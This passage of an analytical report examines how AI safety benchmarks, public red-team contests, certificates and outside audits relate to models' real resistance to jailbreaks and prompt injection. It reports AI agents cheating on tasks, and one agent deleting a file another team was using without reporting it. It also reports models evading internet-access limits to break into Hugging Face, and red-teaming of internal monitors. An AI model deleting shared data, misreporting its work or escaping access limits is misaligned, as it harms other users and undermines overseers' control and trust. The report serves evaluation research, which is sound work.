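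RiskRubric's second version will divide the testing among several companies, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. The chief executive of Tumeryk co-wrote the concept paper for the new version, according to SecurityBrief, and Tumeryk has its own AI Trust Score based on it. Catteddu says testers must keep their raw results for audit and disclose when they are scoring their own or an affiliate's product. Those rules don't address the conflict of interest when a tester gives a competitor's model a low grade and then sells the buyer a filter for it.

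The new version will also attach a confidence index to each score, based on how many testers contributed. As described, the index would not depend on whether the testers agree. A model with scores of 90, 60 and 30 from three testers would get a higher confidence index than a model with a single score of 60. Publishing each tester's score next to the average would let buyers see such disagreements and give researchers the data on agreement that they now lack.

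## Fixed safety tests set against human attackers

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs fixed benchmarks on new models and also pays members of the public to attack models in open contests. It therefore has both sets of results needed for a comparison that the makers of single scores don't appear to have published. If a model's benchmark result predicts how well it holds up against human attackers, buyers can rely on the benchmark, which is much easier to repeat than a contest.

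On December 1, 2026, the company launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public site with both kinds of results. Gray Swan lists 17 benchmarks, 78 reports on individual models and 19 contests.

### How the benchmarks and contests work

Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the items private. Two of the benchmarks test whether jailbreaks, in single messages and longer conversations, can get models to help with chemical or biological weapons. Each covers 54 models and measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Another benchmark, which covers 20 models and involves no attacker, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks (reward hacking).

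The contests began in September 2024. Since then, participants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and won more than $1 million. They don't know which model they are attacking. In the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the platform gave every model a different random name for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so their order was effectively random. This kept participants from crowding onto a famous model, but it didn't guarantee equal effort, because people may spend longer on a model once they find that it is weak. A model that joins late also faces attackers who have had weeks of practice.

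The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the spring 2025 challenge described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives an overall attack success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. The two figures are consistent if sessions averaged three or four attempts.

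Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which it trained partly on attacks from its contests. Developers can pay to have a model tested with Shade before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one such test, in which Shade could send up to 200 messages per scenario, spread over several conversations.

### A hospital assistant in the 2025 challenge

One of the 44 scenarios in the 2025 challenge closely matches the hospital's concern. The agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to get it to reveal another patient's record. All 22 models failed repeatedly on every target behaviour, so none reliably protected the records.

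Across all scenarios about confidential information, attackers succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly and in 29.8% when they hid instructions in material the agent read. The combined rate was 17.1%. The 29.8% rate is more relevant to a hospital whose assistant reads incoming email, and the 7.8% rate is more relevant to one whose assistant only chats with patients.

### The November 2026 contest

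In Gray Swan's latest contest, which ran from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages, or 157,308, succeeded. Gray Swan ranked 24 of the models by their success rate per message. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate, at 0.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 11.4%.

Each model received about 220,000 messages on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Smaller gaps are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent messages, because messages from the same person are not independent. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. If a few experts produced most of those successes, a model's rate depends partly on how much time the experts spent on it.

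The 2.8% is close to the 3.4% per attempt in the 2025 challenge, but the models, goals and attackers all changed, so the similar rates don't show that models have failed to improve. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that models have become substantially more robust since 2024, and that attacking them now takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. A shrinking pool of attackers could lower the success rate even if the models stayed the same. It would have less effect on how models rank within one contest, because every model faces the same pool.

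Fredrikson also said that the public contests use models with their guardrails on, so the results are more relevant to products with guardrails than to models without them.

### Would the benchmarks have predicted the contest?

The most direct check would be to compute the rank correlation between the 24 models' scores on a misuse benchmark and their contest results. By the power formula used earlier, a sample of 24 models gives an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.55. That is a far better test than is possible with the four companies in FAR.AI's July leaderboard. Gray Swan's overview of the tracker doesn't report this correlation.

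Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest model to break in the contest, also did badly on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 94.3%, apparently counting any success within 15 attempts. This is what we would expect if the benchmarks predict contest results, but one model isn't enough to show a correlation.

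Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because the contests supply attacks for the benchmarks. In the 2025 challenge, the researchers sampled up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. This gave them a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 behaviours. For any model in the contest, then, roughly one benchmark attack in 22 had already broken that same model. The rest had broken other models, but they came from the same people, who had probably tried similar ideas on this one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini provided a cleaner test because neither was in the contest, and the attacks worked well on them too.

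Fixed tests should have some predictive power, because attacks that broke the more robust models in 2025 tended to work on the weaker ones as well. If every attack that broke one model also broke all the weaker ones, almost any varied set of attacks would rank the models in the same order.

But the pattern has exceptions. One reusable attack succeeded on 58% of behaviours against Gemini 1.5 Flash and only 33% against Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama was among the models most vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models. A benchmark built around that attack would have overstated Llama's safety.

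The number of attempts also matters here. With one query per behaviour, the benchmark's attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, which leaves little difference by which to rank them.

Benchmarks without attackers are probably a worse guide to how models behave under attack. *A Safety Report* gives GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59% on standard benchmarks and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%, but Conley and Chang's longer conversations, described earlier, broke Gemini 3 Pro 73% of the time. A buyer who saw only the benchmark scores might conclude that Gemini 3 Pro rarely fails and is nearly as safe as GPT-5.2.

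### Does resistance to misuse predict cheating?

A good score for resisting jailbreaks would be more useful if it also predicted how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it. Three of the newest models on the tracker have results for both.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
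| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, so every rank correlation is 1. With three models, though, a given pair of columns would match by chance one time in six. The cheating rates of the two OpenAI models are also too close to separate, so the table in effect compares OpenAI with Google. The cheating benchmark has only 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

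One can include more developers by setting FAR.AI's July jailbreak results beside the cheating rates of newer models.

| Developer | Cost of a universal jailbreak, July | Cheating rate of a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | More than $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | $278 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

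The rank correlation is 0.95, the same as for the company grades, and the evidence is just as weak because it covers only four developers. Using a different Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lowers the correlation to 0.74 because that model cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than any other on the benchmark.

Anthropic's models also varied. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The developer's name is therefore an unreliable guide to how a particular model behaves.

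The prompt-injection benchmark is a reason to doubt that all these traits go together. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on it, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. This is plausible because a developer can train a model to ignore instructions hidden in a web page without training it to be honest about its own work.

In one example from the cheating benchmark, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. A hospital that lets an agent reorganise appointments should worry about this kind of behaviour, which a test of chemical-weapons jailbreaks would not directly detect.

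### What a safety score adds to a capability score

Buyers usually know roughly how capable a model is before they look at its safety. If more capable models are also safer, buyers may learn little from a safety score that they couldn't have learned from a capability ranking.

Statisticians can check this with a partial correlation, which measures how well a score tracks an outcome among systems of equal capability. If the score correlates with the outcome at a, capability correlates with the outcome at b, and the score correlates with capability at c, then

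partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²)).

Suppose a safety score correlates with resistance to attack at 0.6, capability correlates with resistance at 0.5, and the score correlates with capability at 0.8. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation between the score and resistance is 0.2 / 0.52, or about 0.38. The score still helps predict resistance, but less than it appears to before capability is taken into account. If the score had correlated with resistance at only 0.4, it would have added nothing to what capability already predicts.

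*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly safety scores correlate with capability. It put the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks on the same scale, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. The paper then computed the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

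| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Handling older kinds of adversarial text (three tests) | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two tests) | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
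| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three tests) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score and advertise it as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

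Jailbreak tests did not have this problem. If anything, the more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak, though with 26 models only the largest of the three correlations is significant at the 5% level. This supports using attack-based tests to learn something that a capability ranking leaves out. It doesn't show that those tests are accurate, because random scores would also have a near-zero correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues make the same point about low correlations in general.

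A test's scoring rule can matter as much as its topic. Ren and colleagues tested whether models' stated confidence matched how often they were right. The results had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy under one common rule, because that rule also rewards correct answers. The correlation fell to 0.20 under a rule that measures only the match between confidence and accuracy.

They also found that adversarial tests can become less useful over time. One older text test consists of questions chosen because they fooled the best models of the time. It may have measured something distinct from capability then, but by 2024 its results correlated with capability at 0.82. The same could happen to a fixed set of jailbreaks, which is a good argument for refreshing benchmarks with attacks from new contests, even though this makes benchmarks and contests harder to compare.

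In the 2025 challenge, by contrast, more capable models were somewhat harder to break, but the exceptions were large enough that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the correlation as limited. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. The small models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. More reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

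Later results also suggest that capability is a poor substitute for a safety score. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, at its release, led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other leading systems in safety. F5's tables show a similar mismatch between capability and security for GLM-5. The best statistical evidence is still the link that Wang and colleagues found between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, because they adjusted for general knowledge. Artificial Analysis could use its safety and capability rankings to run the same kind of check on many more models.

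### Gray Swan's customers

According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. According to Kahn, it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, test models before release. Developers also fund contest prizes. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others contributed to a $171,800 prize pool, from which Gray Swan paid 161 winners. In October 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for another contest.

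These ties would fall short of some recent standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators who work inside a frontier company shouldn't have other significant commercial business with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Both standards concern evaluators with deep access to a company, so they don't strictly apply to a public leaderboard. The reason behind them still applies, because a rater may hesitate to embarrass a large customer.

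The published results don't appear to favour customers. Google DeepMind is a customer and a sponsor, but one of its models has the worst cheating rate. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, but its Nemotron model came last in the November contest. FAR.AI's separate tests also ranked OpenAI and Anthropic above Google.

Like F5, Gray Swan sells defences. It advertises in *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* that new contest discoveries feed both Shade and Cygnal, a product that protects AI systems in use. Gray Swan may also be rating its own work. On December 2, it added prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", a label that suggests Gray Swan modified or protected Nvidia's model.

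Even if Gray Swan treats everyone fairly, its public benchmarks could favor developers that hire Shade. Those developers can see where their models fail against attacks learned from the contests and fix those failures before release. The public benchmarks draw on the same contests, so their models will probably score better than those of equally careful rivals that didn't hire Shade. Some of the improvement may hold against any attacker, but some may work only against the kinds of attack that Gray Swan collects. To separate the two, a buyer would need to know which models had gone through the private tests and how those models did against attackers with no connection to Gray Swan.

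## Certificates and outside audits of AI companies

A supplier may answer the hospital's questions about safety with a certificate instead of a test result. The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews a company uses to run its AI work. ISO doesn't certify companies. Each company pays a certification body to do it, which makes this an issuer-pays arrangement, although accreditation bodies check the certifiers' work.

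### How a company gets certified

1. The company writes a scope statement, which lists the products, offices and activities that the management system covers. A supplier could include its chat assistant and leave out its agents.
2. It assesses the risks of the AI systems in scope, using criteria that it sets itself, and decides what to do about each risk. It also assesses how the systems could affect individuals and society.
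3. It compares its measures with the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, on matters such as data quality, testing, monitoring and suppliers. It can leave out a control if it records a justification.
4. It runs the system for long enough to have records, carries out an internal audit and has senior managers review the results.
5. In the stage 1 audit, the certification body reviews the documents and decides whether the company is ready. In stage 2, auditors interview staff and look at a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures.
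6. If the auditors find a serious failure, such as a required process that nobody carries out, the company has to fix it before it gets the certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is usually enough.
7. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal.

Auditors look at samples, so they can miss lapses even in the procedures. If staff skipped a required review for 5% of releases and the auditors check 20 releases, they have a 36% chance of finding no lapse (0.95^20).

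### Passing the audit with a weak model

Suppose the hospital's supplier decides to accept an attack success rate of up to 60%. It tests the assistant as planned, measures 55% and records the result, and a senior manager accepts the remaining risk. The supplier can pass the audit because it followed its procedure and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate. An auditor might object that 60% is unreasonable for an assistant with access to patient records, but couldn't cite a limit in the standard. A rival with excellent filters could fail the audit if it kept poor records.

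The Future of Life Institute found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

ISO wrote the standard for any organisation that makes or uses AI, and no single failure rate would suit all of them. A company that follows it has at least decided who is responsible for testing and what they must write down, which should help it notice when a safeguard stops working. MLCommons suggests that certified companies set a maximum resilience gap, which would add a numerical limit to the procedure, but each company would choose its own limit.

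### A certificate that requires attacks

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the AI Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to what the hospital needs. It combines a review of a company's controls with technical testing. Outside testers must attack the agent at least every three months and check it for problems such as harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. The certificate lasts one year.

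Frequent tests catch changes sooner. If a filter breaks on a random day, the next quarterly test is about six weeks away on average, compared with six months for an annual visit. Even six weeks is a long time for products like those SecureBio tracked, one of which changed markedly within a week.

The AI Underwriting Company does not appear to publish an attack success rate at which an agent loses its certificate. A failed test probably leads to repairs and a retest, and puts the certificate at risk only if the company holding it leaves the problem unfixed. In that case, two certified agents could have very different attack success rates, and the hospital would need their latest test reports to see the difference.

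The AI Underwriting Company also arranges insurance for AI agents. An insurer loses money if certified agents fail more often than it expected, so it has a better reason than most certifiers to care whether predicted failure rates are accurate. With enough claims, insurers could eventually check the certificate against real losses, which would be more convincing than any comparison with a benchmark.

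### Do certified developers do better under attack?

Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covering at least some of their AI products. The early AIUC-1 certificates went mostly to companies that sell agents, such as UiPath and ElevenLabs, rather than to the developers of the leading general-purpose models. Many developers also have SOC 2 reports, which concern ordinary data security.

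Anthropic and Google are both certified, but in FAR.AI's July test, finding a universal jailbreak cost at least 50 times as much for Anthropic's model as for Google's. GAO's investigators also got a feasible attack plan from both companies' platforms. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of resistance, though a buyer would have to check each scope statement to see whether it covers the product tested.

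Certified developers could still do better on average. Companies announce certificates but rarely announce that they don't have one, so it is hard to be sure which companies lack one. The results would favor the certificate most if OpenAI held one and xAI didn't. The three certified companies would then take the top three places in FAR.AI's test, but that would happen by chance one time in four.

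No published study appears to have compared the attack success rates of certified and uncertified developers. Even if one found a difference, certification might not be the cause. For example, ten large developers might all have models with an attack success rate of 10%, and ten small developers might all have models with a rate of 40%. If eight of the large developers and two of the small ones get certified without changing their models, the average rate is 16% for the certified group and 34% for the uncertified group. Certification would appear to roughly halve the risk, although the whole difference comes from developer size.

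This is a realistic worry because a large company can afford both a compliance department and a team that works on filters. An older company has also had more time to build both, and has more business customers asking for certificates. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing developers of similar size and age, or by running the same attacks on a developer's models before and after certification.

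A buyer who only wants a prediction may not care about the cause. In the imaginary example, the certificate is useful to a buyer who knows nothing else about a supplier. But it adds nothing once the buyer knows the supplier's size, which is much easier to find out.

### What happens after outsiders find a problem

Other outsiders test the models directly. Government institutes, universities and specialist organisations have published hundreds of reports on frontier models. If developers fix the problems those reports describe, outside testing makes models safer even when nobody turns the results into a score.

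The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence of such fixes. It collected evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, split them into separate findings, and kept the adverse ones that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. It then searched for responses from companies and policymakers.

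| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might be a safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

By this count, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

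A response counted only if the company published a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The four companies in GAO's test said they had since improved their models and safeguards, but those statements are probably too general to count.

Companies may also fix problems quietly, partly to avoid drawing attention to them. If they had done so for half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The Belfer Center researchers therefore conclude only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited. Counting published responses can also overstate how much companies have fixed, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

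This uncertainty makes old test results harder to use. Last year's attack success rate may still be a good forecast if the developer left the weakness alone, but it makes the current product look worse than it is if the developer fixed the weakness without telling anyone. A retest by the same outside testers would show which happened. The researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those that oversight bodies use for food, drugs and transport.

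### Who controls the evaluation

Frontier companies hold the models, logs and data that evaluators need. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), this lets them largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public.

Outsiders can run adversarial tests on public products without an invitation, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, so researchers could lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection from these penalties.

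Invited testers usually face limits on publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that let evaluators publish independently only after it had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company also wrote its own summary of the evaluators' main findings. Its outside testers included FAR.AI and Gray Swan, which publish their own rankings of models.

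OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such delays are common in computer security because they give users some protection while a flaw is unfixed. But the grade a buyer sees in the meantime may leave out a weakness that the developer and the tester already know about. A redaction can make a score misleading for longer if it removes the one result that would have lowered it.

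Money can also affect the results. Evaluators that depend on income from the companies they evaluate may become less useful to everyone else, a risk that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls "evaluator capture". The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges that there are few qualified assessors, so developers can't easily avoid this risk by switching firms. The Forum adds that results are hard to compare without shared technical standards.

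An evaluator that turns down developers' money can still face doubts about its independence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties might influence which attacks a tester chooses to try, even if the attack success rates it reports are accurate.

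The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An assessment of AI agents could fail similarly if it covered only the narrow tasks on which the developer expected to do well.

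After Anthropic promised outside evaluators much deeper access than they usually get, Aswad (2026) questioned whether the company's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. The article, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, appeared in the law and policy journal *Just Security* in October 2026.

### What evaluators can learn from inside

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the access an employee has to staff, documents and internal systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this is the only practical way to assess some risks. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are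 necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Outsiders can't normally reach these systems, so no public score could have included the result.

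METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had less access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

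After these pilots, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessments. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (an interpretability company) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Outside audits vary in length and focus. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If those tests miss a lot, buyers should put less trust in the safety figures OpenAI publishes.

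Critics told NPR that the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers conversations with employees important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

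OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

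Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a reasonable position between the two. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This could matter a great deal if Apollo finds no problems, because a clean report, like a failed jailbreak attempt, is informative only if readers know what the evaluators tried and what they could not see.

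Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive material from the reports but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this paper and the Belfer study, so the two shouldn't count as fully independent arguments for reform.

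Even under these terms, an embedded assessment might not help the hospital choose an assistant. The paper focuses on how developers use AI internally, whereas the hospital is worried about attacks on a product it buys. Embedded evaluators could in principle compare the tested safeguards with those customers receive, and record when the developer changes them. This would help explain why a product's June grade doesn't match its November attack results. But someone would still have to measure the attack success rate. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general point.

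### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an AI accord with the White House in September 2026. On December 3, they agreed to the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
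| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have independent board members check compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) |

The commitments are voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors have to finish. The companies will also choose the auditors.

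It is not yet clear what the auditors will measure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report, their job is to "monitor model safety", and the internal controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits incidents like the one at Hugging Face much better than jailbreaks. An auditor could do this work well without testing whether a chatbot can be made to reveal a patient's record.

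OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz. If other companies do the same, the audits may produce detailed reports on a few internal systems, with different methods at each company. Such reports could be valuable, but nobody could turn them into a ranking.

Auditors can also check whether a company follows its own rules. Illinois already requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with a section of its AI law, which requires them, among other things, to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Such an audit has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because if a developer sets no maximum failure rate, the auditor has no limit to check its models against. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to red teaming, since it asks signatories to have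 qualified independent evaluators test the models.

The timetable makes it hard to audit results at first. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, and the board committees aim to meet by that deadline. At that point, a committee may be able to see whether the controls exist, but it will have little or no record of how well they work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes assurance levels that would show how much readers can conclude from an audit. The levels would help buyers distinguish a review of documents from months of testing with deep access. Its authors include people from the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which both sell assurance services and would probably gain from a larger market for audits. The idea is still useful, because without such labels a company could advertise either a document review or months of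 testing as an "independent safety audit".

The most useful audit for the hospital would test the product as sold, report the attack success rate with the number of attempts and the attackers' skill, and be repeated after major changes, but none of the five commitments requires such an audit.

It will also be hard to tell whether the audits make models safer. All six companies have the same deadline, so there will be no unaudited comparison group among them. FAR.AI's July results could serve as a baseline for the four companies it tested, if it repeats the same attacks in 2027. Testing models from developers that didn't sign, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, could show how much attack costs change without the audits, although those developers differ from the signatories in many ways.

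## How AI scores come apart from behaviour

Developers know which tests raters use and can often run them before a release. They can therefore raise a score in many ways, only some of which make the model safer.

The popular form of Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart originally made the narrower point that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control events.

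A rater might try 20 tricks to get the hospital's assistant to reveal another patient's record and find that eight work, an attack success rate of 40%. If the developer then trained the model to resist those 20 tricks, the next test could find a rate of zero. But criminals use other tricks, and their success rate might fall only from 40% to 35%. The score would have improved by 40 percentage points and the model's behaviour by only five. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a good developer should fix known weaknesses.

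Developers can also game scores deliberately. In 2025, Meta entered Arena's popularity ranking with a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters, but released a different version to the public. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta may not have meant to deceive anyone, since the entry's name included "Experimental".

A rule can stop that kind of swap. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that the version it tests is identical to the one they will release, and it removes the model if the two differ. The innocent kind of gaming is harder to prevent, because no sensible rule would forbid developers to fix the faults that a test reveals.

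### Training on the test

Contamination happens when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling the right response. Contamination may be accidental, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, and people post and discuss benchmark items online. Developers can find and remove exact matches, but reworded copies are much harder to find.

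*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on data similar to a test can raise a model's score. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by the users' votes. Developers receive some of the resulting data. The researchers trained a model on varying amounts of this data and tested it on ArenaHard, whose questions come from the same source. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data in the training mix and 49.9% when the mix was 70% Arena data.

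Some of that gain may be real, since practice on people's actual questions could make a model more useful to them. But Singh and colleagues think developers are largely fitting their models to Arena instead of improving them in general. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of known jailbreaks would probably do well on a safety test that used hidden items from the same collection, but it might do much worse against a new kind of attack.

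Keeping test items hidden prevents a model from recalling the exact answers, but a model that has practised on similar items still has an advantage. Hidden items can also leak, because a rater who tests a closed model through the developer's service has to send the developer every prompt. This is one reason MLCommons left closed models out of its jailbreak benchmark.

A rater can check for contamination by comparing a model's results on old public items and new hidden ones. If the model responds safely to 92% of 500 public items and 80% of 500 hidden ones, chance can't explain the 12-point gap, because the margin of error on the difference is about four points. If other models lose only two points on the hidden items, greater difficulty can't explain most of the gap either.

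### Picking the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is better known for its finding that a few large developers privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues examined about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Picking the best of several results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck makes each version's measured score equally likely to fall anywhere from 70 to 90. A single test gives 80 on average. If a developer tests n versions, their scores divide the 20-point range into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so the expected best score is

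70 + 20 × n / (n + 1).

| Versions tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 86.7 |
| 27 | 89.3 |

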